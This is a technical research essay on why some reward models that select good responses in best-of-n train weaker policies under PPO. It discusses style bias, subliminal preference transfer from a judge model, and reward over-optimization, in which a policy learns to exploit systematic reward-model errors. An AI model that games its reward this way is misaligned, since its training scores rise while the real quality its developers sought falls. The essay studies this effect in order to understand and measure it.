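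One-word answers are also very different from what a policy writes in training. The RewardBench 2 evaluations cover skills such as mathematics and coding, where scoring "freedom" above "love" has no obvious effect. Christian and colleagues note that earlier searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens gave similar patterns, but a policy's responses are often hundreds of tokens long. They did not train any policies, so their remarks about the effect on finished language models are predictions.

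A preference for the style of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, acquired in post-training, is a more plausible explanation. But a reward model can prefer one model's text to another's and still rank each model's own responses correctly. If it takes 2 points off every response from the Tulu policy, the differences between their scores stay the same.

The preference can do harm only if some of the policy's responses resemble Llama's style more than others. This table uses the four responses from the earlier GRPO example and treats their original scores as their true quality:

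| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| GRPO's adjusted value | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Adjusted value if every score is 2 points lower | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Bonus for resembling Llama's style | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with the bonus | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Adjusted value with the bonus | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | 1.34 |

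In this example, the uneven bonus causes GRPO to make the worst response more probable and the second-best one less probable, even though best-of-n with the same reward model would still pick the best response, D.

But a bonus this large would change the top choice on many other prompts. The Llama-based reward models were better than the matched ones at picking among 16 responses from the same policy, so a strong style bias is unlikely at the start of PPO. A weak bias is still possible. Its effect could add up over a long run, because PPO makes the rewarded style more common with each update.

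Writing more like Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also might not lower the policy's scores. That model is better than Tulu 3 8B SFT at mathematics but worse on safety. If the policy picked up abilities along with style, its mathematics should have improved while its safety declined. If it picked up only the style, its training might have gone into changes that barely raise its evaluation scores. Malik and colleagues published only the average over nine evaluations, which can't show whether mathematics improved while safety declined.

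### Whether a reward source's traits reach the policy

*Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked language models' stances through post-training, suggests limits on how much a policy takes on from the model that scores it. It reports that PPO largely preserved the values learned in SFT, and that a stronger KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting values. A preference that the reward model inherited from its base model would have to overcome the same resistance to change the policy.

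In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) report the most direct test under GRPO. They trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B to write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge, normally a copy of the policy's own base model, was either given a system prompt saying it loved a certain animal or fine-tuned towards that preference. The reward was the log probability the judge gave the list. The policy never received the judge's instructions, and the rules barred the animals' names from the lists.

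After 80 updates, Kim and Choi compared each policy with one trained by a judge that preferred a different animal. In 17 of the 46 usable configurations, the policy's own preference had shifted towards its judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount. The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 on their scale, which is within the range they observed, changes the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%.

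When the judge came from the other model family, its scores still reflected its preferred animal and changed the policy, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer of the preference. The other family's judges gave higher scores to different lists, which did not move the policy towards the animal. The hidden preference spread only from matched judges, which is the opposite of what the style explanation would suggest.

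The experiment differs from ordinary reward modelling in that the judges were not trained on preference pairs, the policies were small, and the lists were meaningless. A policy could learn a preference for a visible feature, such as bullet points or a cheerful opening, from any reward model that rewards it, without a hidden signal. Failing to detect transfer doesn't prove that there was none. But the result raises the possibility that a matched reward model passes on some biases more easily than a mismatched one.

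### Measurements that would test the style explanation

A first test needs no new training. For each prompt in the best-of-16 experiment, researchers could measure how typical each of the Tulu policy's 16 responses is of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then check whether the Llama-based reward model from run 15 ranks the more Llama-like responses higher than the Tulu-based one from run 4 does. Comparing only responses to the same prompt would remove any fixed penalty for Tulu's text.

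*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a suitable measure of how typical a text is of a particular model: how predictable the text is to that model, per byte, compared with a panel of other models. Measuring per byte makes models with different tokenizers comparable, and the panel corrects for text that is easy for every model to predict. The paper correlates this measure with reward models' scores, but on chosen and rejected responses from a preference dataset, not on repeated responses from one policy.

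The same measure could show whether PPO moves a policy towards the style of the reward model's starting checkpoint. Researchers would apply it to outputs from the run 4 and run 15 policies on new prompts, at several points in training. If run 15's outputs become more typical of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and run 4's don't, PPO has this effect. If neither run's outputs do, the style explanation is wrong for this experiment. Malik and colleagues report the trained policies' scores, but not how their writing changed.

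Even a clear drift could be a harmless side effect, so researchers would have to change the reward to find out whether the drift causes the gap. In two of their configurations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the transfer disappeared. For run 15, researchers could estimate how many points the reward model gives for resembling Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, subtract them from every score, and repeat PPO. If style is the cause, the policy should recover most of the 3.1 points that separate it from the policy in run 4.

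## Does a mismatched reward model misjudge what the policy writes?

In RewardBench 2, the Llama-based reward models picked better responses from the Tulu policy before PPO training than the matched reward models did. So misjudgement can explain the PPO gap only if it develops later, as training changes what the policy writes, and nobody has measured whether it does.

The suspicion is still reasonable, since benchmarks consist mostly of text from models other than the policy. If a reward model has never learned to judge the policy's writing, its benchmark score may not reliably predict how well it trains the policy.

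### Accuracy depends on which responses are compared

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy relative to a distribution *D* of response pairs:

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(x) = \mathbb{E}_{(y,y') \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\big]\Big]$$

Here *r*\* is the true quality of a response. The expression inside the expectation is 1 if the reward model ranks the two responses correctly and 0 if it doesn't. On a benchmark, *D* is the benchmark's set of pairs. In RL, the pairs that matter are those the current policy generates for the training prompts, so *D* changes with every update. The same reward model could be right on 90% of one set of pairs and 60% of the other.

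Pairs from a single policy are also likely to be harder to judge, because they tend to be closer in quality. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs in which they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs in which they saw almost no difference.

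### An older argument for matching

Meta's researchers had already argued in that report for starting reward models from chat model checkpoints, as they did with their own, so that both would benefit from the same pretraining. In their words, "the reward model 'knows' what the chat model knows". They warned that a mismatch in information could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible.

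For example, suppose a policy can correctly state where an obscure chemist was born, but the reward model can't distinguish the true birthplace from an invented one. The reward model may then give a higher score to whichever answer sounds more confident. A reward model that has learned more facts than the policy could also cause trouble. It would reward specific birthplaces when they are correct, and the policy might learn to name a birthplace even when the answer is a guess.

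Meta's researchers gave this argument as a reason for a design choice and didn't test it against a mismatched reward model. The argument also gives little reason to expect the gap in RewardBench 2, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT got their knowledge from the same pretraining. Reward models built on the two are about equally good at spotting factual errors. Among those that Malik and colleagues trained on the Tulu mix alone, the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.4 on factuality, and the best built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 74.3. The argument applies better to reward models from another model family, but the closest comparisons in Dou et al. and Shang et al. found little or no harm from those.

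### The policy's responses at the start of training

The best-of-16 experiment tests the reward models on responses from the checkpoint where PPO began. The three Llama-based models' picks scored highest, and were much better than the policy's ordinary responses. Malik and colleagues don't report a score for random picks, but the control's picks, which scored 39.7, give a rough estimate, because the control scored 21.9 on the benchmark, close to the 25% expected by chance. If the control's picks were about as good as random ones, the Llama-based reward models raised the score by 15 to 17 points, and the nine matched ones with Tulu data raised it by 8 to 14.

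Best-of-16 depends almost entirely on which responses a reward model scores highest. The selected response has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of being in the reward model's top 10% and a 1 in 65,536 chance of being in its lower half. A reward model could therefore rank the lower half badly and still do well on best-of-16. PPO needs those rankings too, because it also learns from lower-scoring responses by making the worse ones less probable.

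Best-of-16 also used test questions, such as mathematics problems, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu preference mix. A reward model that judges the policy's mathematics well could judge its answers to open-ended requests badly, but this is unlikely in run 15, whose reward model was trained on labelled responses to the same Tulu prompts.

Run 15 also makes the preference data an unlikely cause. Its reward model was trained on the same Tulu mix as the matched reward models in runs 4 and 7, including the pairs with a response from a Tulu SFT model, yet its policy finished more than 3 points below the policies in those runs.

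### How far best-of-16 moves from the policy

Best-of-16 tests a reward model only on responses the starting policy is reasonably likely to write. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy's ordinary ones measures how narrow that test is.

To calculate it, give every possible response a position *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's responses that score lower. A random response is equally likely to have any position. The best of *n* responses has a position below *u* only if all *n* do, which has a probability of *u*ⁿ, so the selected response has a probability density of *n u*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then:

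$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 16, this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Even 1,000 responses per prompt give only 5.9 nats, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is an upper bound. The true value is lower if the policy often writes the same response twice. If a policy has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The formula is nearly exact for long responses. If no response has a probability above 1 in 10,000, the true value for *n* = 16 is at most 0.05 nats lower.

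Beirami and colleagues also derive the exact probability of each selected response, which implies that best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as probable as it was under the starting policy. If the starting policy would write a particular nonsense response once in a billion responses, best-of-16 would return it at most 16 times in a billion, even if the reward model gave it the highest score.

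PPO has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Hundreds of small changes can therefore turn a one-in-a-billion response into a common one. Malik and colleagues report the KL coefficient β but not how far the policies diverged. The PPO objective gives a rough upper limit, since if a policy scores higher on that objective than its starting point did, its KL penalty can't exceed its gain in reward. At β = 0.05, a gain of 2 points allows a divergence of up to 40 nats, more than 20 times the bound for best-of-16.

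### Over-optimization

A reward model that scores the starting policy's responses accurately can become inaccurate once PPO has moved the policy far enough from its starting point. The policy's reward then keeps rising while the true quality of its responses levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas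 fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two formulas, and this β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that improvement. In the RL runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for all sizes of reward model and change only β. At a divergence of 1 nat, log *d* is zero, so the RL formula predicts the same gain for every reward model. The gains from good and bad reward models should differ only as the policy moves further away.

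If drift explained the RewardBench 2 results, the policies trained with Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models would improve together at first, and then the Llama-based reward models would start to reward the wrong things. Meta's researchers warned of the same problem with Llama 2, where a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the chat model's output changes. They therefore collected fresh preference data from the latest chat models before each new round of training.

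### Does drift fit the results?

The RewardBench 2 results are hard to reconcile with drift. If a Llama-based reward model had improved the policy at first and then made it worse, the best-checkpoint scores should reflect the early improvement, but they rose by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. For drift to explain this, the reward model's errors would have to dominate very early in training, or the policy would have to peak and decline before the first evaluated checkpoint.

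A large improvement was also available close to the starting policy. The responses that the Llama-based reward models selected in best-of-16 were much better than the policy's ordinary ones, and their distribution diverged from the policy's by no more than 1.8 nats. If a policy learned to write such responses directly, the KL penalty at β = 0.05 would reduce its reward by only about 0.09 points. Drift alone doesn't explain why PPO failed to capture more of this improvement before the policy began writing text that the reward models judged badly.

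Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. A PPO policy at 1.8 nats may therefore have improved much less than best-of-16 does at the same divergence.

The matched reward model in run 9 is a further difficulty. It scored only 49.8 on the benchmark and 48.0 in best-of-16, so it should have been easier to exploit than the Llama-based ones, yet its policy reached 60.2. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs resist over-optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. If that also held across starting checkpoints, the Llama-based reward models should have resisted over-optimization better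 than run 9's. But their loss on the Tulu policy's responses is unknown. Every model in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments also came from the GPT-3 series, so those experiments can't show how a change of post-training line affects drift.

More recent work also links over-optimization to the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes that performance grows roughly as:

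$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Here *M* is the number of preference pairs and *K* is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Past a certain point, moving the policy further helps only if the reward model also has more data. For the 271,409 pairs of the Tulu mix, the natural logarithm of *M* is 12.5. The formula leaves out constant factors, so 12.5 is only a rough guide to where the benefit stops, but it is well above 1.8 nats. The formula also predicts the same result for runs 4 and 15, since their reward models had the same data. If drift caused the difference between them, the starting checkpoint would need to have an effect that the formula doesn't include.

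### Reward models trained only on Skywork data

Unlike the Llama-based reward models, the two matched reward models trained only on Skywork data were weak in best-of-16 as well as under PPO. Poor judgement of the policy's initial responses is therefore a better explanation for their PPO results than for those of the Llama-based models.

Benchmark results suggest that what the reward models failed to learn depended on their training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on each data mix from five starting checkpoints: three from the Tulu line, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. For every checkpoint, the best reward model trained on Skywork alone scored 8.5 to 12.9 points lower on factuality than the best one trained on Tulu alone, but 7.4 to 22.4 points higher on staying on topic.

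Across the 113 reward models in the larger best-of-16 comparison, factuality was the benchmark domain that correlated most strongly with the results, and staying on topic had one of the weaker correlations. The Skywork data therefore raised benchmark scores for staying on topic, which mattered little for these tasks, and left the reward models worse at spotting factual errors. A developer who looked only at the overall score could miss this, because that score was higher for the Skywork-only reward models in runs 16 and 17 than for the Tulu-only ones in runs 4 to 9.

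The smaller size of the Skywork mix probably isn't the main reason for the weaker policies. According to the formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, going from 271,409 pairs to 80,000 should reduce the gain by at most about 5%, or 0.3 points on a gain of 6. The policy in run 17 finished 1.0 to 1.9 points behind its closest counterparts. The comparison is rough because the formula describes reward-model scores, not benchmark averages, but it suggests that what the data covered mattered more than how many pairs it had.

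### Accuracy as a predictor when all models start from the same checkpoint

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) directly tested whether a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses predicts training results better than its accuracy on other models' responses. All the reward models and policies started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so mismatched starting checkpoints cannot explain any of the results.

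They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard for judging the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, Wen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

$$\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}$$

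*J* is the average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized against the imperfect reward model, and π\* is the policy optimized against the gold reward model. If training on the gold reward model raises the gold score by 2 points and training on the imperfect one raises it by 1.5, the result is 75%. The missing 25% measures policy regret, the loss from using an imperfect reward model.

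More accurate reward models generally led to better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy on the first RewardBench and the share of improvement achieved was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

Wen and colleagues then replaced the benchmark's responses with responses from one model at a time and calculated the rank correlations again:

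| Test responses written by | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, the starting policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| The original mix of models | 0.753 | 0.610 |

If overlap with the policy's writing were decisive, the first row should have the highest values. It has the highest value for PPO, but its lead of 0.038 over the original mix is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.047. It has the lowest value for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues conclude that a useful test may not need responses from the policy itself.

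The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. The most predictive test pairs for best-of-n paired a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO paired a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy harder towards high-quality responses, so the reward model has to judge those accurately. This partly fits the drift explanation, since it implies that accuracy on the policy's typical early responses isn't enough.

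When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite more of the test prompts, accuracy predicted PPO results steadily less well. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with improvement on mathematics under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO. A likely reason is that PPO trains one set of weights on all prompts, so rewards for chat or safety can change how the policy does mathematics, whereas best-of-n handles each prompt separately. The Llama-based reward models could therefore select good mathematics answers and still train a policy whose mathematics hardly improved.

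Wen and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their policies could drift further than those of Malik and colleagues, who used one. Their ten reward models also differed only in how many labels were wrong. The source of the test responses might have mattered more with a reward model that misjudged one particular model's writing.

Random errors alone can't make a policy worse under the simplest account of over-optimization. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then the expected true quality of a response with score *r* is:

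$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_{r^*}^2}{\sigma_{r^*}^2 + \sigma_z^2}\, r$$

The two variances are those of the true quality and the noise. If they are equal, only half of any increase in the score is real, but true quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must be systematic, as when a reward model consistently overrates some kind of text that the policy can learn to write. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in best-of-n. With one gold reward model, the gold score hardly fell as *n* grew. With another, it fell for nearly all the imperfect reward models, even at similar accuracy. All these reward models started from the same checkpoint, so such systematic errors can occur without a mismatch.

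### Measuring drift directly

Researchers could test the drift explanation by repeating the best-of-16 experiment during PPO. At regular intervals in run 15, they would sample 16 responses per question from the current policy and use the reward models from runs 4 and 15 to pick one each. If the Llama-based reward model still picked better answers throughout, drift would be an unlikely cause of the gap. If it fell behind the Tulu-based one as the divergence grew, drift would be a plausible cause. The policy in run 15 improved by only 2.3 points, so its responses should still vary enough in quality for the test to work.

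The researchers should also compare the two reward models on pairs of good and very good responses, because Wen and colleagues found accuracy on such pairs most informative for PPO. They could then apply Meta's remedy from Llama 2 by pausing run 15, collecting new preference pairs from the current policy, updating the Llama-based reward model with them, and resuming the run. If drift is holding the policy back, the policy should then start to improve. To check whether any improvement came from the policy's new writing or just from more data, they could continue a second copy of the run with the reward model updated on the same number of new pairs from the original Tulu 3 8B SFT instead.

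## Can an accurate reward model give a particular policy too weak a training signal?

An accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write. Best-of-n still works well with such a model as long as it ranks the responses correctly. The Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2 did well in best-of-n and poorly under PPO, but nobody has published how much their scores varied across the Tulu policy's responses.

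Razin, Wang and colleagues worked out the theory in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (March 2025), a few months before RewardBench 2 appeared.

### Reward variance

For a given prompt, reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the policy samples:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

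The last expression is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Accuracy depends only on which of the two scores is higher, so dividing all scores by 1,000 leaves it unchanged but divides the variance by a million.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A response that the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to the variance unless its score is extreme. Suppose a reward model scores four responses 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and −1, which ranks them correctly. Policy P writes the first two half the time each, and policy Q writes the last two half the time each.

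| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of its responses | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4 and −1 |
| Average score | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Accuracy on its responses | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.0025 | 0.49 |

With either policy, best-of-16 would almost always return the better of the two responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is the best possible one for best-of-n, whatever its variance.

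### Why a small spread slows training

RL adjusts the policy's weights in the direction that raises expected reward, and it makes slow progress where the slope is shallow. The slope is easiest to calculate for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number θ_y for each possible response and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. If *V* is the expected reward, its slope with respect to one of these numbers is:

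$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

If every likely response scores close to the average, all the slopes are close to zero. The slope is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for P's better response and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for Q's, 14 times as steep. P's better response might be far better than its other one, but the policy would still learn slowly because the reward model scores them only 0.1 apart.

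A shallow slope at the start could become steeper as training proceeds. Razin and colleagues show that it can't do so quickly when the variance is low, because the higher derivatives of the objective are then small as well. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the time *t* that training needs to raise expected reward by a fixed amount:

$$t \;\geq\; \frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

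Here π₀ is the starting policy, and the average runs over the training prompts. *C* depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length, and how strongly changes in the weights affect the model's outputs. The bound applies to improvements in both true quality and the reward model's score.

In the example, Q's variance is 196 times P's. The cube root of 196 is about 5.8, so the variance factor in the bound is about 5.8 times larger for P. The paper's stronger bound for tabular policies uses the square root instead, which makes the factor 14 times larger for P.

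The theorem guarantees that low variance makes training slow, but it doesn't rule out slow training when variance is high. The constant *C* shrinks with the square of the maximum response length, so for responses of several hundred tokens the bound is too loose to predict how many steps a run needs. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small updates, whereas PPO and GRPO estimate gradients from samples.

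### Why different policies need different reward models

Section 3.4 of the paper shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. The proof uses two good responses, A and B. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for B. Some policies write A fairly often but write B with a probability of at most 1/*T*², where *T* can be any large number. Other policies write B fairly often and almost never write A. All the policies start with the same average quality.

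For policies that already write A, the reward model that favours A improves them in a time that doesn't depend on *T*, while the one that favours B takes a time proportional to *T*. If *T* is 100, these policies write B at most once in 10,000 responses, and the reward variance is at most 0.0008. The results are reversed for policies that already write B.

This proof assumes a tabular policy, exact gradients and a weak KL penalty. A real language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so training on one good answer can also make similar answers more likely. The proof shows that such reward models and policies can exist, but not how common they are. Its policies differ in which good response they already write, which could happen within a model family as easily as between families.

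Another theorem in the paper shows that, for almost any two accuracy levels, a reward model at the higher level can train a policy more slowly than one at the lower level. Razin and colleagues note that accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit, and they don't conclude that accuracy is harmful.

### Matched reward models with different variances

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning. They used ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of a response and trained five reward models from the policy's starting checkpoint. These differed in how many of their preference pairs were made up of the policy's own responses. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself, with its scores for half the prompts multiplied by 0.001. This kept the ranking of responses to each prompt correct but removed most of the spread in scores for the affected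 prompts.

Before training, they rescaled each reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.63 therefore means that about 63% of the total variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and the policy can't learn from that part because it doesn't choose its prompts.

| Pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
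|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of training the policy with RLOO, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in true quality. Accuracy correlated negatively with the rise in true quality, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on the others. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in true quality best, with a correlation of 0.94. The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed version of ArmoRM than with the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, one of those models even outperformed the uncompressed ArmoRM, which had a variance of 0.256.

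Variance correlated less strongly with true quality in other versions of the experiment. The correlation was 0.41 with a 1B Pythia policy, 0.26 when that policy had different fine-tuning data, and 0.39 with another reward model as the standard of quality. Each correlation comes from only six reward models. In the table, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses also fall together across the five trained reward models, so only the artificially compressed one separates variance from accuracy.

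All five trained reward models started from a matched checkpoint, yet the highest variance was twice the lowest. A matched checkpoint therefore doesn't guarantee a strong signal, and the choice of preference data can change the signal considerably.

### The same reward models on Pythia and Llama policies

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies with four public reward models. Two come from the GRM project, one built on Gemma 2 2B and the other on Llama 3.2 3B. The third was built on Llama 3 8B with Ai2's older Tulu 2 recipe, and the fourth, RM-Gemma-2B, is an older Gemma model. The table shows the average rise in true quality over three RLOO runs, with the reward variance for the starting policy in brackets.

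| Policy | GRM, Gemma 2 2B | GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | Tulu 2, Llama 3 8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B SFT | 0.176 (0.405) | 0.148 (0.528) | 0.173 (0.544) | 0.108 (0.549) |
| Pythia 2.8B SFT | 0.140 (0.419) | 0.167 (0.518) | 0.131 (0.527) | 0.094 (0.540) |
| Llama 3.2 1B SFT | 0.280 (0.500) | 0.278 (0.562) | 0.320 (0.600) | 0.274 (0.644) |
| Llama 3.2 3B SFT | 0.248 (0.397) | 0.272 (0.453) | 0.248 (0.472) | 0.243 (0.552) |
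| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 (0.261) | 0.124 (0.323) | 0.097 (0.299) | 0.101 (0.336) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 (0.249) | 0.099 (0.301) | 0.091 (0.279) | 0.094 (0.320) |

The most useful reward model changes with the policy, as the theory allows, but variance doesn't explain which one works best. RM-Gemma-2B has the highest variance for all six policies, and the reward used in training rose most with it every time, but true quality rose least with it for four of the six. It is also the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own responses. On Pythia 1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest improvement in true quality.

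The two GRM reward models allow a rough test of whether sharing a model family with the policy helps. If it does, the Llama-based reward model should do better relative to the Gemma-based one when the policy is a Llama model. The results for the 1B policies fit this prediction, with the Llama-based reward model trailing by 0.028 on Pythia, practically level on Llama SFT, and leading by 0.019 on Llama Instruct. Among the larger policies, contrary to the prediction, its lead is 0.027 on Pythia, 0.024 on Llama SFT and 0.003 on Llama Instruct.

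A shared family doesn't appear to increase variance either. The Llama-based GRM's variance is 24% to 30% higher than the Gemma-based one's on the Pythia policies, but only 12% to 24% higher on the Llama policies.

The policy's post-training had a larger effect. With every reward model, Meta's Instruct models had a third to a half less variance than the SFT policies built on the same pretrained bases, and their true quality rose less than half as much. The Instruct models may also have had less room to improve. This comparison changes the policy and keeps the reward models fixed, while RewardBench 2 did the reverse.

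### Does low variance explain the gap in RewardBench 2?

Malik and colleagues cite the finding on reward variance but don't report variances for their own reward models. The Llama-based reward models lead in the ties domain, which partly tests how scores are distributed. This suggests that they aren't generally poor at separating good answers from bad ones. But the domain consists mostly of short answers to simple questions, so results there don't establish how widely these models' scores vary across the Tulu policy's responses.

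A simple formula gives an idea of how large a difference in spread would be necessary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use it to predict how a policy changes early in RL. For a small update of size η, the average of any property *f* of the responses changes by about:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

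The covariance is over responses to the same prompt. If *f* is the reward, the covariance is the reward variance. If *f* is true quality *q*, the covariance equals ρ σ_q σ_r, where ρ is the correlation between quality and reward, and σ_q and σ_r are their standard deviations. Early improvement therefore depends on how well the scores track quality and how widely they vary. This fits the finding that variance and accuracy together predicted improvement best.

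The Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2 improved the policy about a quarter as much as the matched ones did. If their scores tracked quality equally well and progress stayed proportional to this covariance, their standard deviation would have to be a quarter as large, and their variance a sixteenth. For any one policy in the table above, the highest variance is at most 1.4 times the lowest. Razin and colleagues put those scores on a common scale, but the scores in RewardBench 2's PPO runs may not have been, so differences in raw scale could account for some of the sixteenfold difference. For low within-prompt variance alone to explain the weaker improvement, variance would have to differ much more between reward models than it does in the table.

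In their test of the formula, Wang and colleagues edited a reward model to give higher or lower scores for features such as headers and lists, then ran RL from six versions of a policy. Before training, they calculated the covariances from 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. The covariances predicted the ranking of the edits by their effect on true quality over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.89. By step 200, the ranking had reversed, so the strength of the initial signal doesn't determine where a policy ends up. The policy and the edited reward models all came from Qwen3 1.7B Base, so the experiment didn't test the effect of using different base models.

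Malik and colleagues could make the same calculation without training anything, using the scored responses from the best-of-16 experiment. They could compare the spread of the scores and the scores' covariance with correctness between runs 4 and 15 on the questions with checkable answers. A much smaller covariance for run 15 would support the weak-signal explanation. If the covariances were about equal, the Llama-based reward model's signal would have been strong enough at the start, at least on those questions.

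### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would remove the difference between P and Q. If P writes two responses that score 0.6 and two that score 0.5, the adjusted values are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Four responses from Q that score 0.4, 0.4, −1 and −1 get the same values. In the tabular case, dividing the two slopes by the standard deviations gives 0.5 for both policies. For this reason, the lower bound in Theorem 1 doesn't directly apply to GRPO.

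If variance is low because the policy almost never writes the response that scores differently, the division can't help. If response B has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a group of 16 responses contains it about 0.16% of the time. In nearly all the remaining groups, the scores are equal, so the adjusted values are zero.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can also magnify errors. Suppose each of the reward model's scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. For two responses whose scores should be 0.1 apart, the reward model would pick the wrong one about 24% of the time. After the division, such a mistake counts as much as a correct judgement on a prompt where the scores differ by a full point. Razin and colleagues warn of a similar problem with multiplying all rewards by a constant. When the true gradient is tiny, noise can dominate estimates from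 a few samples, and scaling up the reward scales up the noise too. In their preliminary experiments, such scaling did not change the results.

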